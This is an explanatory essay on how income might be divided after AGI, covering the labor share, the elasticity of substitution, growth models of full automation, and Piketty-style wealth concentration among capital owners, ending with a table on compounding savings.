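# Who would capture the economic gains after AGI, and why it is hard to predict

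## What would be divided after AGI, and how economists measure it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all, or nearly all, of the economically valuable work that people do. If it arrives, output could grow much faster than it does today. Everything the economy produces becomes somebody's income, and there are three main accounts of who would receive it. In the first, the owners of capital (machines, buildings, land, companies) receive almost all of it. In the second, growth raises most people's incomes, as it has since the Industrial Revolution. In the third, goods become so plentiful that how they are divided stops mattering much. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because each concerns a different quantity.

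### AGI, takeoff and full automation

Definitions of AGI vary. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Expert surveys often ask instead about "high-level machine intelligence", which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, describes as AI able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Both definitions cover most work rather than nearly all of it, which makes a large difference to how income is divided. Suppose machines did 80% of all work, and the other 20% was indispensable and still done by people. That 20% would be a bottleneck task, meaning that output could not keep growing without it, however much there was of everything else. Pay for it could therefore rise a great deal.

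AI's effect on wages depends on its cost as well as its ability. An AI that could do a surgeon's job for $10,000 an hour would leave surgeons' pay about where it is. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares families of AGI definitions. It credits the economic ones with measuring what society cares about, but objects that they combine a claim about capability with one about the economics of deployment. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) separates the two by defining AGI as human-level ability and "replacement AI" as AI that does almost every task better and more cheaply, making human labor economically obsolete. Arguments about who captures the gains mostly concern something close to replacement AI, whatever it is called.

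Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It could last months or decades, and the division of income partway through need not resemble the division at the end. In the model in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), the share of income paid for AI itself may rise sharply for a while. Then physical capital, which consists of robots and compute (the computing resources AI systems run on), becomes the limit on output. Its share of income then tends to 100%, while the shares of human work and AI tend to zero.

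Most models describe full automation as the end state. In their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel define it as a state in which capital is abundant and every good and service either can technically be automated or has a close substitute that can be. People may still work under full automation, and their wages may even be very high, but production no longer needs them. Live music is a human-intrinsic good, meaning that people value it partly because a person provides it. It is compatible with full automation provided that listeners don't shift their spending to human performers as machine-made music gets cheap. Whether full automation is possible therefore depends on people's tastes as well as on engineering.

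### Output, the labor share and wages

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes. If real GDP grows 3% a year, it doubles in about 23 years. Economists who write about AI often call growth above 30% a year "explosive growth". At that rate, real GDP doubles in under three years.

The labor share is the part of total income paid for work, and the capital share is the part paid to owners of assets. Most models divide income only between these two, so the shares add up to 100%. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the labor share in US nonfarm business, which is about 76% of the economy, was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in a series that begins in 1947. The level depends a good deal on the measure, and economists usually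 quote "about 60%" for the past. The recent decline is also in some dispute. Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, told Patel in a 2026 interview that it disappears in research that holds the accounting rules constant.

A falling labor share sounds like falling pay, but it is quite compatible with rising pay. The average wage equals the labor share times output per worker:

$$w = \lambda \times \frac{Y}{L}$$

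where λ is the labor share, *Y* is output and *L* is the amount of labor. The wage rises whenever output per worker grows by a larger factor than the share shrinks. Something like this happened in the United States over the past year. The labor share fell by 1.6%, according to FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* series, a data page of the St. Louis Federal Reserve, so from about 53.9% to 53.0%. Over the same four quarters output per hour rose 2.1%, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the rise in real hourly pay at 1.0%. (The three numbers don't fit the identity exactly, because the pay figure uses consumer prices and the share uses the prices of what businesses sell.)

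In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) argue that a falling labor share has helped raise wages. Automation reduces labor's share of output but increases total output, and in their data the second effect on wages is larger. They attribute about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share. This result assumes competitive markets. If the labor share falls because firms gain market power, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall with nothing to offset the loss. The result also applies only to average wages, which can rise while wages in some sectors fall.

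### Income, wealth and the Gini coefficient

Income is what a person receives over a period, usually a year. Wealth is the value of what they own at a given moment, minus their debts. In the US, wealth is more concentrated than income. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, gave figures for both in a July 2026 speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards or Drive Income and Wealth Inequality?* The highest-earning fifth of households received 52% of income in 2024, and the lowest-earning fifth received 3%. The wealthiest tenth hold 59% of wealth, and the bottom half hold less than 3%.

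The Gini coefficient summarizes a distribution as one number, from 0 (everyone has the same) to nearly 1 (one person has everything). It equals the average gap between two randomly chosen people divided by twice the mean. Trammell and Patel put the US Gini at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. An income Gini of 0.42 means that two randomly chosen incomes differ, on average, by 84% of the mean income. If everyone's income rose tenfold, the Gini would not change, so it is a good measure of relative position but not of living standards.

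### What each account claims

Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would direct nearly all income to capital owners by removing a current check on inequality. Today, capital needs workers to be productive, so when the rich accumulate more of it, returns fall and wages rise. Under full automation, machines could work with other machines instead, and the capital share would climb toward 100%. Income would then be distributed the way wealth is. If everybody held the same mix of assets, the US income Gini would rise from 0.42 to around 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect even greater inequality, since poorer households hold much of their wealth in ordinary houses, which add little to an automated economy, while the rich own the companies. The rich also save more and earn higher returns, so the gap would compound unless governments redistributed heavily. These predictions concern shares of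 income, and under the essay's definition of full automation, someone with a vanishing share could still be well paid.

In the second account, broad growth, ordinary people can gain even if the labor share falls, provided that output grows by more than their share of it shrinks and that the growth reaches them through wages, pensions and stocks, or taxes and transfers. Barr, who doesn't say which of his scenarios is likelier, describes one in which AI spreads skills that used to require an exceptional education. He cites an experiment in which AI cut the time college-educated professionals took over writing tasks by 40% and raised the quality by 18%, with the weakest performers gaining most. The experiment tested AI as a tool for workers, so it provides little evidence about AI that does the job alone. In that case, broad gains would depend on how large the growth is and on people owning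 assets or receiving income other than wages.

Post-scarcity is a state in which most goods people want cost so little that income no longer limits access to them. If food, medicine, housing and schooling cost a trivial part of even the smallest income, a neighbor's trillion dollars wouldn't stop anyone from getting them. Part of this is broad income growth, expressed as falling prices instead of rising pay. If money incomes stood still and all prices halved every two years, real incomes would rise by about 41% a year. The post-scarcity account adds the claim that people eventually have enough. Trammell told Patel that people might become satiated with machine-made goods so fast that the value of one more unit falls faster than the quantity grows. He doesn't expect this, because new kinds of goods keep appearing. Even the strongest version of the account excludes things that machines can't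 multiply, like a particular beach.

All three accounts can be true of the same economy. Suppose output per person rises a hundredfold while the poorer half's share of income falls from 20% to 2%. That half is now ten times richer. It can buy any ordinary manufactured good, but it won't outbid an owner for a house by the sea. The accounts conflict in two cases: if non-owners' incomes fall in absolute terms, or if something people can't do without, such as land or energy, stays scarce and the owners bid up its price.

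### The elasticity of substitution

Much of the dispute about shares is over the value of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace labor with capital when their relative price changes. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% rise in wages relative to the cost of capital leads firms to use about 5% more capital per worker. At 1.5, they use about 15% more. Economists call the two inputs gross complements when the elasticity is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1.

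The dividing line is at 1 because that is where the fall in capital's price exactly offsets the growth in its quantity. Trammell and Patel illustrate how owners can lose with a few people who own all the oases in a desert. Each new oasis earns its owner something, but if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls proportionally more than the quantity rises, and together they earn less than before. Capital that complements labor loses value in a similar way as it accumulates, while capital that substitutes for labor stays useful, so its owners' share grows.

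The standard way to put this into numbers, which Autor and Kausik also use, is the constant-elasticity production function:

$$Y = A\left(\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

Here *K* is capital, *A* is the level of technology, α sets the weight of capital in production, and σ is the elasticity. If competition pays each input what one more unit of it adds to output, the ratio of capital income to labor income is

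$$\frac{\text{capital income}}{\text{labor income}} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

So when capital per worker grows by some factor, the ratio gets multiplied by that factor to the power (σ − 1)/σ. Start with a capital share of 35%, a ratio of 35 to 65, or 0.54. Now give each worker ten times as much capital and leave technology alone. At an elasticity of 0.5 the exponent is −1, the ratio falls to 0.054, and the capital share drops to about 5%. At 1 the exponent is zero and nothing moves. At 1.5 the exponent is one third, the ratio rises to 1.16, and the share becomes about 54%. The same function also gives output and wages:

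| Elasticity | Capital share afterwards | Output per worker | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |
| 1 | 35% | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 1.5 | 54% | 2.8 times | 2.0 times |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 84% | 4.2 times | unchanged |

The wage roughly doubles in each of the first three rows, although the capital share ranges from 5% to 54%. Workers gain nothing only in the case of perfect substitutes, where output quadruples. Wages can also fall. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), which treats AI as a separate kind of capital, finds that wages fall in the limit where AI replaces workers at a fixed rate. It also finds that wages rise while the labor share falls over a range of elasticities that includes its best estimate.

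If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is only somewhat above 1, capital owners' share of income also rises toward "almost everything" very slowly. At an elasticity of 1.5, capital per worker would have to grow about 44,000-fold for capital's share to reach 95%, which would take some forty years even at 30% a year. With perfect substitutes, a 35-fold increase is enough. The account in which capital owners receive almost everything therefore holds only if capital and labor are close to perfect substitutes or the technology itself changes.

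Past estimates point the other way. Autor and Kausik report that studies mostly find values between 0.5 and 1.5, and their own fits give 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for eleven other rich countries. The economist Brian Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, puts most estimates well below 1. Trammell and Patel accept this about the past, citing a review of 2,419 estimates that found low substitutability in the United States to be a robust result, but they argue that AI changes the value. Those estimates all come from economies where machines needed people for some of the work, and they describe technology that AGI would replace.

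### Evidence from before the event

Other kinds of evidence run into the same difficulty, because no one has observed an economy after AGI. Economic models derive their results from an elasticity that someone has to assume. The history of earlier technologies and the national statistics for 2025 and 2026 describe economies that ran on human work, and political arguments about taxes and property draw on examples of states that needed workers and soldiers. Share prices and interest rates reflect investors' guesses, and surveys collect experts' guesses. The track record of long-range forecasts shows how such guesses have turned out, but never for a change of this kind. Some writers call the change a singularity, a word with three senses, including a point past which prediction fails.

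It is hard to find even a partial preview of a fully automated economy. Trammell pointed out to Patel that industries that seem fully automated still rely on human work further down the supply chain. When that work is counted, the capital share in US computer and electronic products is about 50%. Data on demand are also missing, because many goods that a fully automated economy would sell do not exist yet, and nobody can measure how much people will want them. Imas suggests working backwards from an outcome, such as a labor share of zero, by asking what would have to be true for it to happen and then collecting data on those conditions.

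## Growth models: what full automation does to output and wages

A growth model starts from conditions, such as "machines can do every task" or "people save a fifth of their income", and derives output and pay from them. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Trammell notes that full automation greatly raises output and greatly lowers the labor share in almost any such model. Wages depend on both, so they can rise or fall, and the models differ on which. They also differ on how quickly any of these changes would happen.

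### Korinek and Suh: automation against investment

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) break work down into tasks much smaller than the entries in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory, decoding a student's question and reading the faces in the room. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. A unit of capital does any task below a certain threshold as well as a worker does, and only people can do the tasks above it. The threshold rises as computing power grows. The tasks are gross complements, so having plenty of one doesn't make up for a lack of another.

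When the threshold rises, plentiful capital takes over work that scarce people were doing. This raises wages by making production more efficient, but it also lowers them by crowding displaced workers into the remaining tasks. The efficiency gain is larger at first, but the crowding eventually outweighs it, so with a fixed stock of capital wages rise and then fall. Eventually there are so few human-only tasks that some people have to do tasks that machines can already do. From then on a worker earns only what a unit of capital earns. The economy reaches this point when the fraction of tasks open to machines equals *K*/(*K* + *L*), where *K* and *L* are the units of capital and labor. With ten units of capital per worker, that is 10/11, or 91%. In one example with this much capital and an elasticity of 0.2 between tasks, wages climb until machines can do about 80% of tasks and soon afterwards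 drop by about 85%, so a long period of rising wages would not show that further automation would also raise them.

The stock of capital isn't fixed, though. Automation raises the return on capital, people respond by investing more, and the extra capital makes labor scarce again. So wages depend on a race between automation and investment. Suppose human tasks have no upper limit of complexity, so that machines never do all of them, and that each year machines take over a constant percentage of the tasks still left to people. Putting the parameters of Korinek and Suh's simulations into their formulas gives the following long-run results:

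| Remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse |

Up to 9%, investment keeps pace and faster automation helps workers. Between 9% and 18%, capital becomes the constraint, and each further point of automation costs two points of wage growth. Above 18%, human tasks run out faster than capital can accumulate, and wages sink to the return on capital and stay there. The growth rates are so high because capital in the simulations is very productive, so the shape of the relationship matters more than the numbers. (The March 2024 text says that the labor share goes to one in the middle range. That must be a slip for zero, because wages growing at 6% in an economy growing at 18% become a vanishing part of it.)

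In the National Bureau of Economic Research abstract, Korinek and Suh say that wages may rise forever "if automation proceeds sufficiently slowly". The condition in the March 2024 text is instead a thick enough tail of complex tasks. Mathematically, these are the same requirement, because both limit how fast human-only tasks run out. That rate is the speed of the automation threshold multiplied by the thinness of the tail.

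If human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines can eventually do all of them, and wages then collapse however much people have saved. Korinek and Suh think there might be a maximum because the human brain has finite computing capacity. With their starting values, the wage falls 64%, from 1.40 at the beginning to 0.50 after full automation.

The March 2024 version simulates four cases. When machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows at about 2% a year and wages nearly keep up. When full automation takes 20 years, wages grow slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are over, while output growth settles at 18% a year. When it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the last case, AI quickly takes over a large block of work, but people keep doing a long tail of tasks. Wages collapse here too, but they grow again from around the ninth year, once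 capital catches up. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) likewise says that wages may decline "even if full automation is never reached". Slowing automation can raise wages in the AGI cases, but society gives up a growing fraction of output.

### Restrepo: pay at the price of compute

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models the long-run state of an economy with two inputs, human skill and compute. AGI here means that each kind of work can be done with a finite amount of compute, though that amount may be impractically large. In the model, compute is limited at any moment but grows without bound.

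Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand for output to keep growing, or else its value rises without limit. His examples include energy, food, logistics, science and security. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while the rest of the economy grows, without its price rising excessively. He suggests that hospitality, crafts, literature and academic economics may be supplementary.

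His first result is that all bottleneck work eventually uses some compute. This seems to contradict comparative advantage, which suggests that people would specialize in some of the essential tasks and trade with the machines. But the number of people is fixed, so if only people supplied some essential input, it would stay constant while the machine-made inputs grew. At some point, moving a little compute to the lagging input would add more to output than using it anywhere else.

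Production then changes from multiplicative to additive. Before AGI, people and computers each make the other more productive. Afterwards, a worker who does a job simply frees the compute that the job would have used. If all work is bottleneck work, output is

$$Y = A\,(Q + H)$$

where *Q* is the stock of compute, *H* is the compute it would take to replace all human work, and *A* is what one unit of compute adds to output. Each worker earns *A* times the compute needed to replace them. That isn't zero, because compute has other uses. Suppose replacing an accountant takes chips that could earn $200,000 a year designing drugs. A firm would then pay an accountant up to $200,000, and no more. People in supplementary work that machines leave alone earn less than the cost of replacing them, since otherwise it would pay to automate them too.

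If all human work is worth 100 units of compute and machines supply another 100, output is 200*A*, and workers receive half of it, 100*A*. If machine compute then grows to 10,000 units, output rises about fiftyfold, to 10,100*A*. Workers are still paid 100*A*, now just under 1% of the total, and the owners of compute receive the whole increase.

When this would happen depends on how much compute it would take to do the work people do. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹. Even at the low estimate, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10²⁵, so compute would have to grow about 80,000-fold to match them. The figure for computers comes from a 2023 source, and a machine may need far more or far less computation than a brain to do the same work. Restrepo also cites a long-run ceiling of 10⁵⁴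 for computers, which would make human work negligible by comparison.

Restrepo also proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before. If they were lower, some workers could move to a zone without AGI, produce as they used to, and make more there than they had been adding outside it. This would raise total output, which is impossible because competitive markets in his model already get the most output from the available resources.

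The proof applies to workers as a group, not to each worker, and it assumes that compute and skill are the only scarce inputs. If the zone also needs land or energy, it has to compete with the AGI economy for them, and the proof no longer holds. Restrepo expects this problem to be limited, in part because AGI would help expand the supply of both.

Restrepo's result differs from Korinek and Suh's, in which workers lose 64% of their pay, mostly because the two models have different starting points. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute, and his model contains no other machinery. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, the wage after full automation equals the wage in an economy where machines do nothing. But their workers start out much better off than that because they have machines that complement them, and they then lose the advantage of being scarce. Restrepo's result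 therefore guarantees today's wages only if the comparison can leave out the capital that makes today's workers productive.

The transition to full automation can be smooth or abrupt. If compute is the constraint, machines take over the least demanding tasks of each occupation first, workers gradually move to the harder ones, and total wages rise throughout. If algorithms are the constraint, compute sits idle until the next breakthrough and can be put to use immediately when it comes. Workers in an occupation may then earn a large premium while only they can do something essential, but their pay drops suddenly when machines can do the occupation's last task.

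### How fast output would grow

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, give a simple argument for explosive growth. Once machines can do all the work, including building more machines, capital can grow without workers. Output then grows exponentially even if technology doesn't improve, as long as people reinvest enough of it. If technology does improve, each machine can build more machines per year than the last one could, and growth keeps accelerating. Automating production is enough to start this process, though automating research would speed it up.

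Trammell and Korinek give two reasons to doubt the usual objection that natural resources would run short. These resources receive under 5% of income, a share that has not risen appreciably, and people use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to Earth. In their model, a fixed resource eventually stops growth from accelerating. But if the resource receives 5% of income, long-run growth is still 20 times the rate of technological progress, so progress of 1% a year gives growth of 20% a year.

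In a 2023 review, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued for taking explosive growth seriously. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI released GATE, an integrated assessment model. It links AI development to the economy, much as climate economists use such models to link emissions to the economy.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made the best-known argument for slower growth in 2019. As Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe it, bottlenecks may hold growth back, though growth could still explode if AI fully automated both the production of goods and the production of ideas. Jones and Tonetti's own paper calls the bottlenecks "weak links". When tasks are complements, even an infinite amount of some of them leaves total output finite, because the scarcest task sets the limit. They give a formula for the gain from making some tasks infinitely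 productive:

$$\frac{Y_{\text{after}}}{Y_{\text{before}}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Here *s* is the share of GDP currently spent on those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so at an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely productive software would add about 2% to GDP. Jones and Tonetti also try a third of GDP, roughly half of what the economy pays for labor, as a stand-in for all cognitive work. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, making all of that work infinitely productive raises GDP by less than a fifth. The result is very sensitive to the elasticity. At 0.5 GDP rises by 50%, at 0.75 it more than triples, and at 1 the gain has no limit.

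To estimate when this would happen, they first measure how much past growth came from automation. They estimate that if US firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of the growth since then in total factor productivity (output relative to the capital and labor used) would have been lost. The measurement is rough because they used ChatGPT's Deep Research to find out which tasks firms had automated in which years, a step they themselves call "heroic".

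They then simulate the future under two assumptions. If AI continues the pattern of US private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income in the equations then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Both simulations base their pace on earlier technology, so they don't set an upper limit on growth if AI improves faster than computers did.

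*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links, the tasks not yet automated that hold back total output. The two sides accept most of each other's economics. Trammell and Korinek agree that capital and labor are complements today, and Jones and Tonetti agree that growth explodes once the last weak link is gone. They disagree about when, or whether, that will happen. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) notes that computers invert matrices very quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert, and argues that growth won't speed up until the vast majority of such links are gone. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) takes its title from the same argument.

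Trammell and Korinek's model also gives a reason to doubt that weak links last. If a machine that does the remaining work can be built at some price, however high, rising wages for that work will eventually make the machine worth building, even if machines never improve. Weak links can therefore be permanent only if some tasks can't be done by a machine at any cost, or if people refuse to hand them over.

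Restrepo's model lies between the two. Output grows as fast as compute, or faster if AI also does the science, but it doesn't explode, because he takes the growth of compute as given. In Trammell and Korinek's model, by contrast, a larger economy builds more machines. Which of these two models is closer to reality depends largely on an engineering question: how much a booming economy could speed up the construction of chip factories and power plants.

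Estimates for the near future concern partial automation, so they are of little use for predicting the effects of AGI, but they vary widely too. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and got 0.7 points a year. The Catalan newspaper Ara (June 2026) reported that Aghion expected AI to add more than one point "over a decade". That fits his earlier estimate only if it means more than one point each year, since one point spread over ten years would be 0.1 points a year, close to Acemoglu's figure. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030. Even in that scenario, wages outside cognitive occupations grow faster than they would without AI, because people move out of cognitive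 work and demand for everything else rises.

### Whether wages would rise or fall

Restrepo's additive formula makes people and machines perfect substitutes. Full automation doesn't require this. Trammell gives an example in which machines can produce without limit on their own, but people still add a little to what the machines do. With the technology terms set to 1, it is

$$Y = \left(\sqrt{K} + \sqrt{L}\right)^2$$

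which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 2. Start with one unit of capital and one of labor. Output is 4, and the wage is 2, half of the total. Now raise capital to 10,000. Output becomes 10,201, the wage becomes 101, and the labor share is 1%. The share has fallen from 50% to 1%, just as in the worked example for Restrepo's model, but pay has gone up fiftyfold instead of standing still. A forecast of the labor share alone can't tell these two worlds apart.

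The other assumption that matters is returns to scale. Returns are constant if doubling all the machines and all the people doubles output. They are decreasing if output less than doubles because land and minerals haven't doubled, and increasing if a larger world gains from finer specialization. Trammell works out what plentiful capital does to wages in each case, assuming that all capital is alike and that technology which makes workers more productive stands still:

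| Returns to scale | Machines are good but imperfect substitutes | Machines are perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | Wages may rise or fall | Wages fall |
| Constant | Wages rise | Wages stagnate, at a level theory doesn't fix |
| Increasing | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Trammell argues that under constant returns, full automation would leave workers no worse off, even if a robot could do a person's work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Many people expect wages to collapse in that case because nobody would hire a person. But the electricity would become more valuable because each kilowatt-hour could produce many more goods, and the owner of the power plant would earn a lot without making the worker poorer. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots with immigrants who have the same mix of skills as the existing population. Once the economy has built enough equipment for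 the larger workforce, wages return to their previous level.

However, Trammell and Korinek also describe "labor-depleting" technology, which can cut wages even under constant returns and with no shortage of natural resources. Capital can become either robots that work alone or equipment for people to work with. As robots improve, investors move capital from equipment to robots until both earn the same return, which leaves people with less equipment. If equipment receives a third of the income in the part of the economy that employs people, wages fall with the square root of robot productivity, so robots a hundred times more productive would cut wages to a tenth. Wages rise only if the technology that helps workers improves more than half as fast as the robots do. Restrepo's zone without AGI wouldn't protect workers in this model, because they would have to rent their equipment at a price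 that robots had driven up.

Matthew Barnett has argued that AGI could eventually push wages below subsistence, meaning below what a person needs to stay alive. In a comment on Trammell's post, he said that the conditions it describes, decreasing returns and close substitution, were almost exactly his own. The two disagree about how likely these conditions are. Barnett called them "fairly plausible". Trammell considers constant returns a reasonable approximation because so little of today's income goes to natural resources, but he adds that this holds only fairly close to current conditions. An economy with thousands of robots per person would be far from current conditions, so the approximation might not hold there.

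The size of the effect depends on how easily other inputs can replace the scarce resource. Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource, such as minerals, that always accounts for 10% of income. This reverses the result even in their most favorable case, in which machines take over only 1% of the remaining tasks each year and there are always tasks left for people. Wages now peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years labor is no longer scarce.

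Their formula can also be used to calculate how far wages would fall once machines were perfect substitutes. With a resource share of 5% and fixed technology, a thousandfold increase in the combined number of people and machines lowers the wage by 29%, which would leave most workers in rich countries well above subsistence. But output rises about 700-fold, and the rent on land rises with it, so the wage rents only a thousandth as much land as before. A worker could still afford most manufactured goods but be unable to rent the field that grows their food. Whether Barnett's outcome follows from this model therefore depends mainly on how much land and energy it takes to keep a person alive, and on how far better technology can reduce that amount.

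Resources could also be a harder limit than this. Trammell and Korinek note that if nothing can replace resources beyond some point, they eventually stop output from growing, and their share of income rises toward 100%. The gains from AGI would then go to landowners, while workers and the owners of robots would both receive a shrinking share of income.

### What assumptions can settle

Models like these help identify the assumptions behind a conclusion, so someone who rejects the conclusion can look for the assumption to dispute. The claim that cheap robots must lower everyone's wages depends on either decreasing returns or capital moving away from human workers. The opposite claim, that more capital always raises wages, assumes that all capital is of one kind. The models can't show which assumptions will hold, and in places they leave unclear what an assumption means.

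Korinek and Suh's low final wage is an example of this. To find where wages would settle under perfect substitution, they fit a production function to today's economy and then raise its substitutability to the maximum while holding another parameter, the weight on capital, constant. Trammell objects that nothing justifies holding that parameter constant. Holding a different combination of parameters constant would fit today's economy equally well and could put the final wage almost anywhere. He reports having confirmed this with Korinek. Assuming that the economy stays the same except that machines can replace people is therefore not enough to determine the final wage.

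Past estimates of how easily technology substitutes for labor don't show how easily AGI would, since they describe the technology that AGI would replace. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* relies on such estimates when it calls the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI at which wages start to fall "empirically implausible".

Better data might not soon help us predict who gains, either. Jones and Tonetti simulate three scenarios in which AI continues past automation. If machines take over every task at some date, capital's share of income ends at 100%. If they approach that point without ever reaching it, the share stays near 36%. If about 3% of tasks stay with people for good, it falls to zero, because people hold the only scarce input and labor receives all the income. For the next 75 years, income per person follows practically the same path in all three scenarios.

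## Models of ownership: how capital owners could receive most income

If capital's share of income rose toward 100%, each person's income would depend on what they owned. Most growth models don't show how ownership is divided, because they treat the owners of capital as a single group. Other models track how wealth is distributed among families and countries. Most writers on AGI start from one that the French economist Thomas Piketty built for an economy that still needed workers.

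### Piketty's gap and Rognlie's objection

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, Piketty compares *r*, the yearly return on capital, with *g*, the growth rate of the economy. When *r* is larger, owners can spend part of their capital income and their wealth can still grow as fast as the economy. At a return of 5% and growth of 1%, a family needs to reinvest only a fifth of its capital income to keep pace with the economy. If it reinvests more, its wealth grows faster than the economy.

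Trammell and Patel take Piketty to mean that inequality then grows without limit through the generations, unless large wars, spendthrift heirs or strong redistribution interrupt it. Piketty's *About Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2015) makes a milder claim. Families' wealth also depends on chance, such as how well their investments do and how many children share an inheritance. These shocks keep moving families up and down the wealth distribution, so inequality settles at a finite level, but that level rises steeply with the gap between *r* and *g*. In his simulations, widening the gap from two percentage points to three raises the richest 1%'s share of wealth from 20–30%, as in Europe or the United States today, to the 50–60% they held in Europe before the First World War.

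The standard objection is that the gap will narrow if the rich keep accumulating capital. Rognlie (2014), in *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital*, argues that extra capital lowers its own return, and that the return falls by a larger proportion after subtracting wear. For example, a machine that earns 10% of its price each year and loses 5% to wear has a net return of 5%. If more machines push the gross return down to 9%, a fall of a tenth, the net return drops to 4%, a fall of a fifth. Rognlie calculates that if capital doubles relative to net income, capital's share of net income halves at an elasticity of substitution of 1 and rises by about half only at an elasticity of 4. Of the 31 estimates he cites, 30 are below 2.

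Piketty had inferred a high elasticity of substitution between capital and labor from eight rich countries, where the value of capital and its share of income both rose between 1970 and 2010. Rognlie found that housing accounted for roughly 80% of the rise in value relative to income. Housing's share of income rose by 3.4 percentage points, while the share going to all other capital fell by 1.9. Higher house prices are very weak evidence about whether machines can replace workers. In *Testing Piketty’s Hypothesis on the Drivers of Income Inequality*, Góes (2025) used 30 years of data from 18 advanced economies and found no sign that a wider gap between the return on capital and economic growth raises income inequality or the capital share.

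Piketty put little weight on automation. In 2015 he wrote, "Maybe robots and high capital-labor substitution will be important in the future", but he thought real estate and energy mattered more at the time.

### Why the correction might stop

Trammell and Patel agree with Rognlie about the past, but argue that under full automation the return on an extra machine no longer has to fall, because the machine doesn't need a worker.

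This also changes what *g* is. In Piketty's account, growth comes mostly from population and technology, and fast growth keeps old fortunes from pulling ahead. If nearly all income is capital income and technology stands still, growth comes from reinvestment, so *g* is simply *r* times the average fraction of income that owners reinvest. Faster growth then does nothing to protect those who fall behind. A family's wealth, measured against everyone's, grows each year by approximately

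$$(s_i - \bar{s})\, r$$

where $s_i$ is the fraction of its income that the family reinvests and $\bar{s}$ is the average. A high return multiplies whatever difference in saving there is.

Families would start this race from very unequal positions. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all or owe more than they own. Stocks are the asset most likely to gain from automation, and by Trammell and Patel's figures the wealthiest 1% own 54% of the public stock that households hold, the next 9% own 39%, and the poorer half own 1%. That works out to a Gini coefficient of 0.90 even if holdings are equal within each group, so the true figure must be higher. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The poorer half keep about half of their wealth in real estate, and most of that value comes from the building or from having neighbors. (For the price of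 a median American house, Trammell and Patel note, you could buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana.)

If everyone then saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and had the same luck, inequality would be extreme but stable. Trammell and Patel expect saving rates and returns to keep differing from person to person.

Differences in saving alone can make wealth much more unequal. Suppose two families each start with $1 million and earn a 20% annual return. One reinvests 90% of its income, so its wealth grows 18% a year, while the other reinvests 60% and its wealth grows 12% a year.

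| Year | Wealth, reinvesting 90% | Yearly spending | Wealth, reinvesting 60% | Yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.0 million | $20,000 | $1.0 million | $80,000 |
| 10 | $5.2 million | $105,000 | $3.1 million | $248,000 |
| 20 | $27.4 million | $548,000 | $9.6 million | $772,000 |
| 30 | $143 million | $2.87 million | $30.0 million | $2.40 million |

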